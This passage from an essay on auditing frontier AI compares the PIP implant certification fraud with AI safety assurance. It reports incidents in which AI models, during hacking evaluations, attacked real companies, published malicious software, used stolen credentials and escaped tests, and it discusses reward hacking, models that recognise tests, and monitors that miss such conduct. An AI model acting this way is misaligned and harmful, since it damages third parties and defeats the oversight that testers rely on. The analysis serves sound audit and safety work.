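Testing is still useful, because a model that completes a difficult intrusion in a test has the skill, whether or not it thought it was being watched. An assessor can therefore give nearly full weight to a bad result and less to a good one. This rule works better for skills than for behaviour. When Anthropic recreated its incidents, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might not have taken those actions on the real internet, and Anthropic says it is cautious about how far the results apply there.

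### Certified paperwork and a dangerous product

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants from industrial-grade silicone instead of the medical grade. It held a certificate from the German certifier TÜV Rheinland throughout. According to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants*, the certifier assessed PIP's quality management system, as EU rules required for this type of device, and never tested the implants. The scandal emerged in 2010 after doctors noticed that unusually many implants were rupturing (Jeanneaud, *French court finds German firm liable in implants scandal*, 2013). DW's *European court rules women have little chance of compensation* (2017) reports that about 300,000 women in 65 countries were affected.

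Courts have disagreed about whether the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, should have noticed the fraud by the breast implant manufacturer PIP. A French court ruled in 2013 that TÜV Rheinland had "neglected its duties of checking and vigilance", but an appeal court overturned this (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers don't generally have to inspect the products themselves and may rely on the manufacturer's data (DW, *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants*, 2017). It added that they must act on evidence that a device may not comply. A further French ruling went in the victims' favour, after which TÜV Rheinland told Medical Xpress (2018) that PIP's fraud had been "undetectable".

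A French court later disagreed. Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* reports that the court found that from 2002 onwards the amount of gel PIP ordered did not match the number of implants it produced, and that somebody should have noticed. Comparing those two figures requires neither a laboratory nor medical knowledge. Someone auditing an AI developer could make a similar comparison. If Larkfield's log lists 12,000 test attempts but its servers recorded only enough computing for 3,000, the mismatch needs explaining.

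PIP's managers set out to deceive their certifier, so the case doesn't show that paperwork makes honest companies careless. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a more general pattern, which they called decoupling, in which organisations adopt formal procedures to look legitimate while their daily work carries on much as before. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". As *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it, a document meant to test whether a system is safe becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves it.

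A review procedure can also fail when staff take it seriously. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company checks its training environments, the tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. Faulty environments can teach a model to cheat. By the spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month and found problems in over 10% of the environments in use. Automated monitors had flagged some of the faulty environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms. An auditor who checked only that somebody had reviewed every warning would have missed these mistakes.

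Auditors can avoid this by checking the decisions themselves. For example, they could take 50 dismissed warnings, have a specialist examine the environments, and count how many dismissals were mistakes. This costs far more than checking for signatures, which is probably why auditors often don't do it.

### A hazard that the standard leaves out

To measure a model's hacking skills, Anthropic switches off some safeguards and has the model break into a fictional company's computer to retrieve hidden text. In four incidents in 2026, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, Irregular, was connected to the internet.

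Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a company invented for the evaluation. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real. A fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, took place in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

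The table compares common requirements with this failure. The answers are judgements, and some of the requirements are newer than the incidents.

| Requirement | Would it have caught the open connection? |
|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | No. Anthropic was running such tests when the incidents happened |
| Use outside evaluators | No. An outside partner built the faulty environment |
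| Publish a model card or transparency report | No. The usual fields don't cover how testers contain a model |
| Hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Possibly, through the controls on suppliers, if the company had listed the partner's environment as a risk |
| Report serious incidents | No. A company can report only what it has noticed |
| Monitor models for unintended access, as in the September accord | Probably, if the monitoring covers safety tests, which the text leaves unclear |
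| Check that the test environment is sealed before each run | Yes |

The last requirement comes from the rules that Anthropic introduced for its partners in August. Meeting it needn't take long, since a tester can try to open an outside website from within the environment. Few standards would have required this check, because they treat safety tests as a source of evidence and overlook that testing a very capable model is itself dangerous. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' frameworks and found that they covered when to test and when to halt development or deployment. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a similar gap. Its risk processes apply to models deployed externally but only in some cases to those deployed internally, so it may not cover a test before release.

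An auditor reading random transcripts would almost certainly have missed the incidents. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006. A random sample of 59 would have had about a one in 400 chance of including any of them, and a sample of 1,000 only a 4% chance. Checking the network settings would have been much more effective, because the connection was open whether or not the model used it to attack anyone.

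No committee can list every hazard in advance, so many standards include a general duty to identify risks. This duty covers hazards the drafters never thought of, but someone at the company still has to think of them. For example, Anthropic says it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its limits. It says other gaps are likely to remain.

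### What the proposed remedies leave unsolved

In a safety case, the developer starts with a claim, such as "Lark 3 is safe enough for staff to use", and has to show step by step how the evidence supports it. A checklist can leave open whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposed them for frontier models and suggested that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

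The outside review of DeepMind's scheming argument shows how useful the structure can be. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months and found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", nor said whether "the model" included its tools or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also disputed the premise that a model needs exceptional stealth to do severe harm. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a bad code release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, though nobody was hiding anything in either case. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the objection still holds because the CrowdStrike failure cost at least $2 billion in Britain alone.

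That review took one person about four months, which would be hard to repeat for every release. A safety case also relies on the same tests as any other assessment, so a model that misleads the testers undermines the argument too. More fundamentally, Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to write these arguments after they have built the model. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. A developer that starts its safety case a month before launch can no longer change the decisions it made while building the model.

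**Reviews triggered by changes** address the problem of outdated evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that become invalid when an important assumption stops being true, such as which version or safety settings customers use. Important changes are hard to define because AI auditors, unlike financial auditors, have no agreed thresholds for what is material. If every change triggers a review, the auditors will never finish, but if only large changes do, 50 small ones can add up unnoticed. A change-based review would also have missed the open internet connection if that connection had been there from the first day.

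Continuous monitoring can catch problems that nobody predicted, as long as the monitor recognises them. AISI reports that during one of its own tests, which was misconfigured and impossible to solve, the model set off a security alert by trying to reach the institute's systems through code it ran on an outside service. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that evaluators and developers typically have one AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning.

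Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour, and the classifiers in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of the three incidents. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The live monitors' results also somewhat overstate their reliability, since Anthropic built them after it knew what had happened. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Companies may also accept weaker monitoring. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its own tests showed that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and treated the model's alignment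 as the main safeguard.

**Unannounced checks** prevent a company from tidying up before the auditor arrives. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which followed the PIP scandal, requires certifiers to carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years and test samples of the product. A surprise visit to Larkfield could show whether staff run the tests in the policy, but Lark 3 may recognise a test whether or not the visit was announced. For that reason Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was less convinced by sampling ordinary use, because it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen." Sampling would also expose customers' conversations to the auditor. It is probably best for checking whether test results match ordinary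 behaviour, and a poor way to look for rare disasters.

Standards bodies and developers can also revise their requirements after incidents, as Anthropic did within about a month. Under the revised requirements, its partners should confirm that each exercise has a solution, as well as checking that the environment is sealed, because a model that can't complete a task tends to look for other ways to do it. They should also monitor every run live and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), since a description may be wrong. Legislators are much slower. The EU's new rules for medical devices began to apply in 2021, 11 years after the scandal over PIP's implants.

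But revising a standard quickly may fix the wrong problem. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on. A standard based only on the July account would have required better-sealed test environments, which would not have prevented the incident at AISI the same month. AISI (2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

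Revision also depends on someone noticing the incident and reporting it. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped from a test, and the first two affected organisations Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions. For the most severe risks, waiting for an incident could mean that a catastrophe happens before anyone writes the requirement that might have prevented it.
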